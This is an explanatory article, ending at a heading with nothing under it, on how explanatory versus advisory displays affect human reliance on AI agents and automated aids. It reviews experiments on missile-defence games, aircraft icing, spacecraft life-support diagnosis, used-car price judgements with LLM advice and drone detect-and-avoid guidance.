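# Explanatory and advisory displays: how what an interface shows changes human reliance on AI agents

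## What the two kinds of display show, and how reliance on them is measured

An AI agent is a program that acts toward a goal with some independence, such as by steering a vehicle, picking targets in a simulation or filling in forms on the web. People who work with an agent or are responsible for it mostly know it through a display. An explanatory display shows what the agent perceives, why it acts or what it plans, without telling the person what to do. An advisory display recommends an action or a decision. Researchers have compared the two since the 1990s, first in cockpits and lately with agents that run on large language models (LLMs). They still disagree about which display helps people decide more accurately, follow wrong advice less often, work faster and notice more of the agent's errors.

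The same screen can show either kind of display. In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022) had 180 people play an online game in which they defended cities from missiles. Three new missiles appeared every four or five seconds, 30% of them were not heading for a city, and drifting clouds hid parts of the screen. An aiming agent could move the crosshair for the player, who could take back control at any time. The researchers set the agent to make the wrong decision 20% of the time, either targeting a harmless missile or ignoring a dangerous one.

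Over this scene they drew six different overlays, one for each group of 30 players. One overlay traced the path of every missile and where it pointed, which is information about the situation. Another put a red triangle on each missile that the agent recognised as a threat and a green polygon on the rest, so that the player saw the agent's perception. The plan overlay joined the targets with lines in the order in which the agent was aiming at them. And in one version the missiles carried numbers to indicate which ones the player should hit, which is advice. (The other two were red squares that grew larger and more opaque with a target's priority, and a small graph of how well player and agent were doing.)

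Daronnat and colleagues drew a similar distinction. They called an overlay "descriptive" if it informs the player's own decision and "prescriptive" if it guides the player toward a particular choice. But they labelled the red and green shapes prescriptive, although a shape only shows how the agent has classified a missile. They also labelled the numbers descriptive, although the numbers amount to instructions. The label for the shapes is at least reasonable, because marking a missile as a threat comes close to an order when the only thing to do with a threat is to shoot it. Still, the experiment's main comparison, which favoured the descriptive overlays, does not cleanly compare explanation with advice.

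The distinction between explanatory and advisory displays predates the game. In *Explanatory tool for decision support on data-fused panoramic cockpit displays*, Coxell, Shorter and colleagues (1995) tested simulated military cockpit displays that gave "explanations, rather than advice", to keep the pilot in the decision loop. The displays showed the zones in which a hostile aircraft could engage with its missiles, and participants worked out for themselves which of three aircraft posed the highest threat.

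### Stages of automation and levels of transparency

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work that automation can take over into four stages, based on how people handle information: acquiring it, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying the response out. In the missile game, spotting a missile behind a cloud is acquisition, working out whether it will hit a city is analysis, picking the next target is choice, and moving the crosshair is action. A display of the situation helps with acquisition and analysis, and an advisory display also helps with choice.

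Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, built three aids that differ in this respect. Their participants, engineering students, monitored the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, in which a valve might jam or a sensor fail. The simplest aid named the fault and left the planning and repair to the operator. The second also listed the actions to take. The third carried out the whole procedure itself once the operator confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a rising degree of automation, where an aid ranks higher if it does more within a stage or extends into a later one.

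Human-factors researchers call the two kinds status displays and command displays. A status display reports the situation as an aid has inferred it, and a command display gives one action to carry out. The inference can be wrong. If the aid names the wrong valve, an operator who believes the diagnosis will repair the wrong thing, even without being advised to. People may be poor at catching such mistakes. In a second experiment by Coxell and colleagues, participants judged whether explanations for a single hostile aircraft were correct, and they failed to pick out the faulty ones when the explanations were given as text.

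The four stages fit less well where an agent already acts, as the aiming agent does whatever the overlay shows. The design question is then what a window onto that agent should contain, and Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, took it up for the US Army Research Laboratory. They started from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Their model, SAT for short, applies those three steps to the agent:

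- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers why: the agent's reasoning, and the constraints it took into account when planning.
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen next, with the likelihood of success or failure and the uncertainty in the forecast.

An operator does not always need every level. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning in between. Some information is also hard to assign to a single level. Daronnat and colleagues put the missile paths at Level 2 because a missile's path is the reason the agent aims at it, so the same lines both showed the situation and explained the agent's behavior.

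"Proposed actions", on Level 1, can be either explanation or advice, depending on who carries out the action and what decision remains for the person. If a robot will drive a certain route unless somebody stops it, a line on the map describes what is about to happen, and the person has only to decide whether to step in. If a planning agent draws the same line and waits for a commander to approve it, the line is a recommendation. In the missile game the distinction is still unclear, because a player who has taken over the crosshair can simply follow the agent's lines from target to target. LLM agents raise the same difficulty. Their users see a trace, which is the record of plans, steps, stated reasons and screenshots that the agent leaves. If the agent pauses to ask for approval, the last planned step in the trace is also advice about what to approve.

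Some displays fall between explanation and advice. In work on how remote pilots should keep uncrewed aircraft clear of other traffic, NASA (2016) distinguished three types of display. An informative display gives the pilot the essential facts about a hazard but no guidance on manoeuvres. On a suggestive display, an algorithm offers a range of possible manoeuvres and indicates which are advantageous and which are not. A directive display recommends a specific manoeuvre. Suggestive guidance goes beyond explanation because the algorithm has already marked actions as safe or unsafe, but it is less than advice because the person usually still has several good options to choose from.

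### Four outcomes and a formula

Reliance is whether a person accepts, corrects or overrides an agent's output. Judging that reliance also requires knowing whether the output was right. There are four possible outcomes, because the person can either accept or change an output that is either right or wrong.

| | The person accepts it | The person overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | appropriate reliance | under-reliance |
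| **The output is wrong** | over-reliance | appropriate override |

Chen and colleagues had a version of this table in 2014, with one more row, for an operator who rightly rejects the agent's output and then makes a mistake of their own. That cannot happen when there are only two possible answers, because overriding a wrong answer leaves only the right one. For such two-answer tasks, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how reliance and accuracy fit together. The final decision is right in exactly two of the four cells, where the person follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. If *a* is the share of cases in which the agent is right, then

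accuracy = *a* × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong advice overridden).

When an agent is right more than half the time, people's accuracy can improve simply because they defer to it more. For example, people who cannot tell right advice from wrong and accept 70% of it will be correct 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) with an agent that is right 70% of the time. If they accept all of its advice, they will be correct 70% of the time.

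In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking price in an advertisement was reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 advertisements with photographs and technical specifications, along with advice the researchers had generated beforehand with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. They had queried the model three times for each car, once with only the photographs, once with only the specifications, and once with both for an overall verdict. Participants saw only the overall verdict in condition C1, and all three verdicts, each with a short written reason, in C4. Both displays are advisory, and C4 adds explanation to the advice. The researchers chose the advertisements so that the overall verdict was right on exactly 75% of trials, judged against the opinion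 of three automotive experts.

Participants in C1 followed right advice on 67.8% of the trials where the AI was right, and overrode wrong advice on 43.8% of the trials where it was wrong. In C4 the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. The formula gives

- C1: 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%
- C4: 0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 66.9%

So accuracy rose by five percentage points, even though over-reliance also rose, from 56.2% of wrong verdicts accepted in C1 to 64.6% in C4. With *a* at 0.75, right advice came up three times as often as wrong advice, so accepting one percentage point more of the right advice offsets accepting three points more of the wrong advice. Here, acceptance of wrong advice rose by less than one point for each point that acceptance of right advice rose.

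The fuller display barely helped participants tell good advice from bad. They accepted right verdicts more often than wrong ones by 11.6 points in C1 and 12.8 points in C4. If they had accepted right and wrong verdicts equally often, at each condition's overall acceptance rate, the predicted gain would still have been about 4.6 of the 5.1 points. The gain also depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. If participants had behaved the same way with an AI that was right on fewer than about 47% of trials, they would have done worse in C4 than in C1. Participants did worse in every condition than the AI would have done alone, which was 75%.

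The evidence for this result is stronger for right advice than for wrong advice. The other two conditions, which showed three verdicts without reasons and one verdict with a reason, had results of 63.1% and 63.9%. Across all four conditions, people's treatment of right advice differed significantly (*p* = 0.0008). Their treatment of wrong advice did not (*p* = 0.218), but each condition had only 240 such trials. Pooling the conditions by whether participants saw the separate verdicts gives firmer evidence of harm. People overrode 35.8% of wrong advice with the separate verdicts on screen, against 41.9% without them (*p* = 0.04). Written reasons made no detectable difference to how people treated wrong advice.

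When the photo verdict and the specification verdict agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the two verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues had arranged the advertisements so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both sets. Agreement therefore carried no information about correctness, but participants still treated it as confirmation. The results don't show that people ignore useful warnings, because conflict was no more informative than agreement, and participants received no feedback from which to learn how informative either was.

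### Trust ratings, and what counts as good reliance

Many experiments ask people how much they trust the agent, because this is easier than scoring every decision. But trust is an attitude toward a system as a whole, while reliance is behaviour in particular cases. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A person may accept output from a system they distrust because they are short of time, or override a system they trust because they are sure of their own judgement. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 of which also collected subjective measures. They argue that trust measures do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

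In the missile game, for instance, players rated the statement "I can trust the agent" on a seven-point scale, while the software timed how long they controlled the crosshair themselves. Daronnat and colleagues report that players with the plan overlay left more of the aiming to the agent than players with the missile paths did, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. Control time has the advantage of measuring behaviour, but it does not show whether a player took over from an agent that was about to miss or from one that was aiming well, so it cannot distinguish over-reliance from sensible delegation.

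Chen and colleagues want displays to produce calibrated trust, meaning low trust in an unreliable agent and high trust in a reliable one. They state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that reveals an agent to be unreliable should make people trust it less. A designer who sees trust fall after adding an explanatory display therefore cannot tell whether the display works without checking how reliable the agent was.

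Outcome counts also leave out how people reached each outcome, and two people can end up in the same cell of the table for different reasons. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for evidence. Manzey and colleagues could observe it directly because the gauges in their simulator stayed hidden until the operator clicked on them, then appeared for ten seconds. This let them see which readings an operator had consulted before accepting a diagnosis. Some operators accept a wrong diagnosis without checking it. Others open the right gauges but discount what they read or fail to take in a contradictory value. A display that makes checking easier might help operators who never checked, but do nothing for those who looked and did not register the value.

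The standard itself is also disputed. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the fourfold table outcome-graded reliance, meaning that accepting an output was appropriate if the output turned out to be right. Suppose two loan applicants have identical details, and an AI predicts that both will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By the table, the loan officer was right to follow the AI in one case and wrong in the other, though nothing distinguished the cases when the officer decided. Or suppose a person who gets 60% of cases right is working with an AI that gets 99.999% right. Deferring is obviously sensible, but the table will still record over-reliance on the rare occasion when the AI errs.

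Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which asks whether the person had reason beforehand to expect the AI to do better than they would. This standard can differ widely from grading by outcome. In the used-car study, a participant who accepted all 16 of the AI's verdicts would have scored 75% on average, better than the average participant in any condition. Graded by outcome, that person over-relied on every wrong verdict. Graded by strategy, accepting everything was sound if the person had reason to think the AI was the better judge, but the task gave no feedback and so did not itself provide such a reason. Experimenters can count outcomes, but to grade a strategy they need to know how well each person would have done alone and what that person could have known. The outcome standard is therefore more practical for experiments, though a single instance of over-reliance should not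 be taken as evidence of a foolish decision.

When a task has more than two possible answers, people can also get perfect reliance scores by outcome and still do poorly. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Both accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Working alone, Avery is right on 80% of images and Blake on 50%, so with the AI's help Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, and Blake only 55%. Neither over-relies nor under-relies on the AI. The gap comes from Blake being worse at the task, which the table does not record.

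The strategy standard implies that a display has to help the person tell when to rely on the agent. A person who knows only the agent's past record can do no better than defer to whichever party is usually better, so the pair will never beat the stronger of the two. To do better, the person has to distinguish the cases the agent is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. Experienced photographers do this when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, because they know that snow makes it unreliable. An explanation from the agent could in principle help people do the same, but Fok and Weld argue that it will do so only to the extent that it offers verifiability, meaning that the person can use it to check easily whether the output is right. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, a person can check the claim by tracing the path. Highlighting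 the words that led an AI to classify a film review as positive is less useful, because the person still has to read the review to check the classification.

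## The case for showing the situation and leaving the choice to the person

Ease of checking is also the main argument for leaving advice off the display. Suppose an aid that watches for ice on an aircraft reports ice on the wings when the ice is actually on the tail. A pilot who reads "wing ice" can compare that report with how the aircraft is behaving, and may notice that the two don't fit. To catch the same mistake, a pilot who reads only "lower the nose" would have to work out what kind of ice would justify that instruction and then look for signs of it, which is a lot to do in an emergency.

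Defenders of status displays also need to show that, when the aid is right, people do nearly as well with these displays as with instructions. If pilots handled ice much better with a correct instruction than with a correct status report, a designer might reasonably accept some extra harm when the aid is wrong.

### Experiments with right and wrong information

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, asked 32 people to identify aircraft. One group had no aid, one saw the status, one saw a recommendation and one saw both. All three kinds of aid saved time. When the aid was wrong, it did the least harm to the group that saw only the status, and more to the group that saw both. So showing the situation alongside a recommendation may not be enough to protect people from a wrong recommendation. But each group had only about eight people, so the result needs support from other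 studies.

The best-known support comes from Sarter and Schroeder's (2001) experiment on aircraft icing. Ice can cause the wings or the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back) to stall, or lose lift. The remedies conflict, so a pilot who mistakes one stall for the other will make things worse. The pilot has to lower the nose and add power after a wing stall, but pull the nose up and retract the flaps after a tailplane stall.

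*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-wrote, describes the set-up of Sarter and Schroeder's experiment. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups, which had either no aid, a status display showing where the ice was, or a command display showing the appropriate response. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight and nowhere in four. The aid's information was right 70% of the time. The researchers also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

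Correct information helped pilots in either format, and wrong information left them worse off than pilots with no aid. Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. With an aid, they stalled 18% of the time when its information was right and 89% of the time when it was wrong. Bragg and colleagues combine the results for the status and command displays, so the figures don't show how much the two differed. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was particularly harmful with command displays, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Manzey and colleagues, reviewing the experiment, attribute the harm mainly to pilots following the aid even though the shaking they felt contradicted it.

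The stall figures help explain why defenders of status displays care so much about the cases in which the aid is wrong. Right information lowered the stall rate by 12 percentage points and wrong information raised it by 59, so it took about five correct reports to make up for one wrong one. At 70% reliability the combined stall rate comes to

0.7 × 18.1% + 0.3 × 88.9% = 39.3%,

which is worse than the 30% for pilots with no aid. On the same figures, the aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time just to break even. This is only a rough guide, because pilots might follow a more reliable aid more readily and then stall even more often when it failed. Still, when errors cost this much, a display that makes them somewhat less harmful can be worth more than one that makes correct information slightly more useful.

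The reason the command display was worse is less certain, because descriptions of the study differ. Bragg and colleagues say one group saw the location of the ice and the other saw the recommended response, while Manzey and colleagues say the command display gave both. If the command group saw only the response, its pilots may have done worse because they lacked the location, rather than because they had advice. If they saw both, the result matches Crocoll and Coury's, and the advice itself is the more likely cause.

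Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in command-and-control decisions. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, the study compared an aid that automated information with three that automated the decision to different degrees. All four improved performance when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, people decided less accurately than without support, most of all when the aid recommended a specific decision as the best one.

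### Errors of omission and commission

The usual explanation for these results is automation bias. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, distinguishes two errors this bias can produce. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows an automated instruction or warning without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. The concept is now used beyond cockpits. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses it in AI-enabled decision support, for both high-risk and low-risk work.

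Skitka measured both errors with 80 students, who did a computer task modelled on flying an airliner. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and said what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always accurate.

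| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.9 instructions followed | no instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

The aid was useful overall, even though it led to both kinds of error. Only one student made no commission errors, and 23% followed all six wrong instructions.

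The students underestimated the aid, so excessive faith in it does not seem to be the reason. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Attention is a more plausible explanation. Steering needed constant attention, and a gauge that had gone into the red returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who waited for an announcement could easily miss the change. But even if they spent less effort watching the gauges, the students with the aid steered no better than the others and found the task just as difficult.

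Commission errors are harder to explain, because the instruction at least alerts the person that there is something to check. Skitka considers two accounts. People may act before they look for other evidence, or they may see it and give it less weight than the aid's message. The case for status displays is easiest to make if the first account is right. A command display, as Bragg and colleagues put it, saves the crew the step from diagnosis to choosing an action. Without that step, the pilot can act without thinking about the state of the aircraft. A pilot who has to decide what to do about tailplane ice will probably recall how it affects an aircraft, and may realise that the controls feel wrong for it.

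On the second account, a status display may still help, because it and the contradicting evidence are both about the aircraft's condition. A pilot who reads "wing ice" but sees signs of a problem at the tail can notice the conflict directly. If the display gives an instruction instead, the pilot can notice the conflict only by remembering which condition the instruction is meant for.

Skitka's experiment does not test this reasoning, because its aid gave instructions and no group had a status display for comparison. Status displays also might not do much to reduce omission errors. If the aid fails to detect ice, a screen that reports no ice is as misleading as a command display that shows no command. Defenders can answer that a good status display shows more than the aid's latest conclusion. The interface that Bragg and colleagues proposed showed how icing had developed over time and gave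 a continuously updated indication of the system's own reliability. A pilot could in principle notice a worsening trend or falling reliability before the aid raised any alarm. But the interface also had a command display, so its designers did not think that information about the situation was sufficient at every stage.

### When the status report is wrong

A status display helps people catch errors only if they check what it reports, and they may not. The strongest evidence for this comes from Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment. Fourteen people worked with each of the three aids, and each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

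When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, six of the 14 people who saw only a diagnosis followed it (43%), as did seven of the 14 who also saw recommendations (50%) and five of the 14 whose aid did the repair (36%). These differences were not significant. Of the 14 people who worked without an aid, only one misdiagnosed the fault. Seeing a diagnosis and choosing the action themselves therefore gave people little or no protection against a wrong diagnosis.

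The record of which gauges people opened is also evidence against the proposed mechanism. If recommendations discouraged checking, people who received them should have opened fewer of the gauges they needed, but they opened about as many as people who received only a diagnosis. Of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every gauge they needed to see that it was wrong. The people who caught the error spent longer on each reading that did not fit the diagnosis, while the others moved on as quickly as they had when the aid was right. Coxell and colleagues' result with faulty text explanations is consistent with this.

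Defenders can reasonably reply that a wrong status report may do a lot of harm and still do less than a wrong command. The experiment is too small to tell us much about that comparison. With 14 people in each group, even six errors against 11 would not have been statistically significant (*p* = 0.12 by Fisher's exact test). Both groups also saw the diagnosis. Choosing a repair is supposed to make people reconsider, but operators who had already accepted the diagnosis could pick the matching repair from a menu with little further thought.

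The icing experiment is a problem for this reply, though, because the step from "tailplane ice" to the trained response was short there too, and the status display still seemed to help. One possible explanation is that the pilots felt the shaking whether or not they looked for it, while the operators of the life-support system had to click on a gauge to see any contradicting evidence. That would fit Fok and Weld's view that what matters is how easily a person can check the output. But no experiment here varied the display and the ease of checking together, so this remains a guess.

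A status display that reports "wing ice" gives the aid's conclusion, and a pilot who accepts it has handed over the diagnosis, even if the pilot still chooses what to do. In a survey by Bragg's team, 93% of the 386 airline pilots who responded said that they detect ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots cannot always see the tailplane, so they may have little evidence of their own for checking a report of tail ice. The argument for leaving the choice to the person is stronger when the display also shows the evidence behind the conclusion, or when the person can get that evidence another way.

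### Simple aids, small samples and urgent decisions

The aids in these experiments were simple. The icing aid had to distinguish ice on the wings, ice on the tailplane and no ice, and the life-support system had nine possible faults. In both tasks, a correct diagnosis largely determined the response. If the task were planning a route or a battle, an aid that showed only the situation would leave far more for the person to work out.

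Defenders could argue that if leaving one short step to the pilot reduces the harm from errors, leaving a larger decision might reduce it further. This is possible, but a harder decision also takes longer and gives people more chances to go wrong when the aid is right. The same pilot survey found gaps and misconceptions in what pilots knew about icing, and a pilot who misunderstands tailplane ice may respond badly to an accurate report of it. Training might fix that for a few well-defined emergencies, but is less likely to help with problems that nobody has seen before.

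The samples were also small. Only nine pilots flew with each display, making 20 approaches each, so the habits of two or three pilots can shift a group's average. The defenders' best answer is that recommendations did more harm than status information across three different tasks, namely aircraft identification, icing and command-and-control decisions. Manzey and colleagues' result is an exception, though a weak one given its size. Researchers have since pooled many such experiments in a meta-analysis of degrees of automation.

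The other concern is speed, because people need time to turn a status report into an action, but the evidence suggests that this delay is small. Crocoll and Coury's participants saved time with every kind of aid. In the life-support task, recommendations did not make people faster while the aid was working correctly. People took 28.3 seconds on average to send the right repair order with only a diagnosis and 28.5 seconds when they also had a list of actions. However, pilots have much less than half a minute in some emergencies, such as the near-collisions for which cockpit displays command a climb or a descent.

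Bragg and colleagues write that a command display may be preferable when a pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of sometimes taking the wrong action. They prefer a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. A stall close to the ground meets both sets of conditions, because the pilot has very little time and the wrong recovery could be fatal. Defenders of status displays can fairly say that the severity of a mistake should decide the choice of display when the aid is wrong three times in ten, as this one was. That argument would be much weaker if the aid were almost never wrong.

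## The case for recommending or guiding the action

A person can understand a situation well and still respond wrongly or too late. Supporters of advisory displays argue that information protects people only if they can turn it into a suitable action in time. If the aid can work out the action faster and more reliably than the person can, leaving that step to the person causes delays and mistakes.

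Drones are a good test of this argument. A drone pilot cannot look out of a cockpit for other aircraft, so a "detect-and-avoid" system finds them with sensors and shows them on a screen. The pilot then has to choose a turn or a change of altitude, normally ask air traffic control for permission, and enter the manoeuvre. In *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System’s Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear*, Santiago and Mueller (2015) timed these steps in simulations with professional drone pilots. In their first experiment, pilots who avoided the other aircraft took a median of 27 seconds to send the manoeuvre after the alert if they got permission first, and 16 seconds if they did not. When the alert came less than 15 seconds before the pilot would lose safe separation, pilots lost separation in 16 of 18 encounters.

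An earlier alert would fix some of those cases. It is harder to say whether pilots who have enough time still need help choosing what to do.

### Four displays for avoiding other aircraft

Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, had 16 US military drone pilots fly four simulated missions each, with a different display every time. On each mission, six to eight other aircraft came close. The pilots' job was to stay "well clear" of them, which means keeping a set margin of distance and time. A pilot lost well clear if three things were true at once: the aircraft were on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally, they were less than 450 feet apart vertically, and they had less than 35 seconds left by the formula

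time left = (*r*² − *D*²) / (*r* × *v*),

where *r* is the distance between the aircraft, *v* is the speed at which they are closing and *D* is 4,000 feet. For example, two aircraft 12,000 feet apart and closing at 300 feet per second have 35.6 seconds left, so they are about to lose well clear while still more than two miles apart. A loss is therefore a loss of margin, and none of the losses in this experiment became a near mid-air collision.

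All four displays showed where each aircraft was, its relative altitude and an alert if it was a threat. The alerts ranged from "monitor" to "maneuver now", which came when 25 seconds or less remained before a loss. The displays differed in how much they helped the pilot find a way out:

- The information-only display gave no further help.
- The vector planner added an arrow that the pilot could rotate around the drone's symbol. The arrow changed colour to show what level of alert to expect on that heading. The pilot could test altitudes in a similar way.
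- Stratway+ drew yellow bands over all the headings and altitudes that would lead to an alert, without the pilot having to test them. If a loss had become unavoidable, green bands marked the quickest way to regain separation.
- Omni Bands also drew bands automatically, but their appearance showed how serious the alert would be: dashed yellow, solid yellow or red.

The researchers counted only losses that they judged to be the pilot's responsibility, leaving out those caused by another aircraft's sudden manoeuvre, for example.

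| Display | Encounters in which the pilot lost well clear | *p*, compared with information only |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | just under 20% | – |
| Vector planner | about 10% | 0.087 |
| Stratway+ | 6% | 0.016 |
| Omni Bands | 4% | 0.001 |

Both banded displays did significantly better than information only. The evidence that they did better than the vector planner is much weaker (*p* = 0.09 for Omni Bands and 0.56 for Stratway+), and the two banded displays did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.21). Mueller and colleagues made six such comparisons without correcting for their number. A standard correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only the difference between Omni Bands and information only would remain significant. That difference is also large. The total severity of the losses, which combines how long each lasted and how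 close the aircraft came, was also much lower with Omni Bands (3.7) than with information only (34.4). It was 30.9 with the vector planner and 18.8 with Stratway+.

Even with 70 to 80 seconds of warning, pilots with the information-only display lost well clear in 9 of 36 encounters, compared with 8 of 96 for the other three displays together, so lack of time does not explain the result. Pilots who had plenty of warning still chose manoeuvres that did not open enough distance, or turned back toward their route while the other aircraft was in the way. To avoid these mistakes, a pilot has to estimate where two moving aircraft will be after a turn, which a computer can do for every heading at once. With Omni Bands, no pilot lost well clear through a poor manoeuvre, a slow response or an early return. The few losses happened when the aircraft were already moving apart, a case in which a software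 flaw prevented an alert.

The vector planner could give pilots much the same predictions, but only one heading at a time. In *UAS Pilot Evaluations of Suggestive Guidance on Detect-and-Avoid Displays*, Monk and Roberts report that 14 of the same 16 pilots ranked Omni Bands first. On average, the pilots thought the vector planner made them slightly worse at staying well clear than they were with the information-only display, even though they had about half as many losses with the planner. They also rated it harder to use. Searching for a safe heading during an encounter seems to have annoyed them more than it hurt their performance, though in two cases a pilot using the planner responded too slowly.

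### What the bands do not settle

The guidance in this experiment was almost always right. Half of the pilots flew with simulated sensor error, but it typically shifted the displayed position of another aircraft by only about 19 feet horizontally and 10 feet vertically between readings. This error did not measurably change the number or severity of losses. Mueller and colleagues never had the bands mark a dangerous heading as safe, so they could not measure over-reliance. In the icing experiment, most of the harm came from wrong information.

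Two details suggest that pilots would sometimes have followed bad guidance. When another aircraft was an acceptable 500 feet above or below, sensor error could make its altitude appear to jump and set off false alerts, and some pilots then manoeuvred unnecessarily. On two occasions, far too few to estimate a rate, pilots using Stratway+ turned back to their route too early, possibly because the software that calculated the bands assumed a drone that handled differently from the simulated one. If so, the bands showed a heading as safe before it was, and the pilots took it.

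Both sides can also cite the bands as support, because suggestive guidance falls between explanation and advice. Supporters of status displays could say the experiment shows the value of a better picture of the situation, and supporters of guidance could say it shows the value of sorting the pilot's options in advance. The result does count against the narrower view that people need only the facts and an alert. Pilots with the information-only display had both and still lost well clear in nearly a fifth of encounters.

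### One recommended manoeuvre or a choice of several

Recommending one safe heading might help pilots more than marking all of them. Rorie and Fern (2015), in *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots*, tested this with nine drone pilots and four displays. One display showed information only, and the other three added a vector planner, a single recommended manoeuvre, or both.

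The recommendation cut the time pilots spent entering a manoeuvre by 46% to 70%. Total response time, from the alert to the final command, fell by about a third, but with only nine pilots the drop was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). Pilots took 12 to 15 seconds to contact air traffic control whichever display they had, so the recommendation did not help them notice a threat or decide that they needed to act.

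Part of the time saved may also have come from the controls rather than the advice, because the system filled in the autopilot controls with the recommended manoeuvre and a pilot who agreed had nothing to type. Rorie and Fern think pilots were faster both for this reason and because they did not have to work out a solution, but their experiment cannot separate the two effects. Pilots followed the recommendation 70% of the time, so they were not simply accepting every one.

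Santiago and Mueller counted losses of well clear with the same four types of display. The recommendation alone reduced losses only slightly. Adding both the recommendation and the planner cut them by about half, but none of the differences were significant. The evidence that a single recommendation improves safety is therefore weaker than the evidence for bands. However, the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the definition of well clear and the alerts between studies.

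Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, showed nine professional remote pilots videos of two encounters with another aircraft. One display used yellow bands to mark the headings to avoid, and the other drew a recommended route around the other aircraft. Eight of the nine pilots preferred the recommended route, and the ninth had no preference. The pilots also rated the route system as more competent (*p* = 0.011) and trusted it more (*p* = 0.033).

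This result is weaker support for telling pilots what to do than it appears, because the two displays used different software. The bands came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance standard for drones, which used only the current positions and movements of the aircraft and updated its guidance every second. The route system also used information about where both aircraft intended to go. In the videos with bands, a simulated pilot always turned to the nearest permitted heading, then turned back as soon as the bands allowed. The drone zigzagged, and in one of the encounters it never got past the other aircraft. In the videos with a recommended route, the drone passed smoothly behind the other aircraft. Participants were therefore comparing a good manoeuvre with a poor one as well as two kinds of guidance.

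Some participants said they would have turned the other way, toward the far edge of the bands. The display allowed this, but they were watching videos and could not try it. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put the bands at a disadvantage. None of the videos showed a wrong recommended route, so we cannot tell from the higher trust ratings whether pilots would have trusted the route system too much.

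In their comments, the pilots generally said the individual bands were clear, but they often could not see how following them would get the drone safely past the other aircraft. The route display made this easy to see because it drew the whole solution, the other aircraft's path, and how close the two would come. The recommendation therefore also explained the system's plan. The route display did not seem to make pilots less aware of the situation. They picked out the correct diagram of the aircraft's tracks 81% of the time with the route and 78% with the bands.

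Stroeve and colleagues give another argument for recommending one route. Engineers tune collision-avoidance systems in large simulations, which need a model of how the pilot will respond. If a display leaves many headings open, different pilots will choose different ones, and a system that works well with the simulated pilot may do worse with real pilots. A single recommendation makes the response easier to predict, if pilots follow it.

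### Commands in the last half-minute

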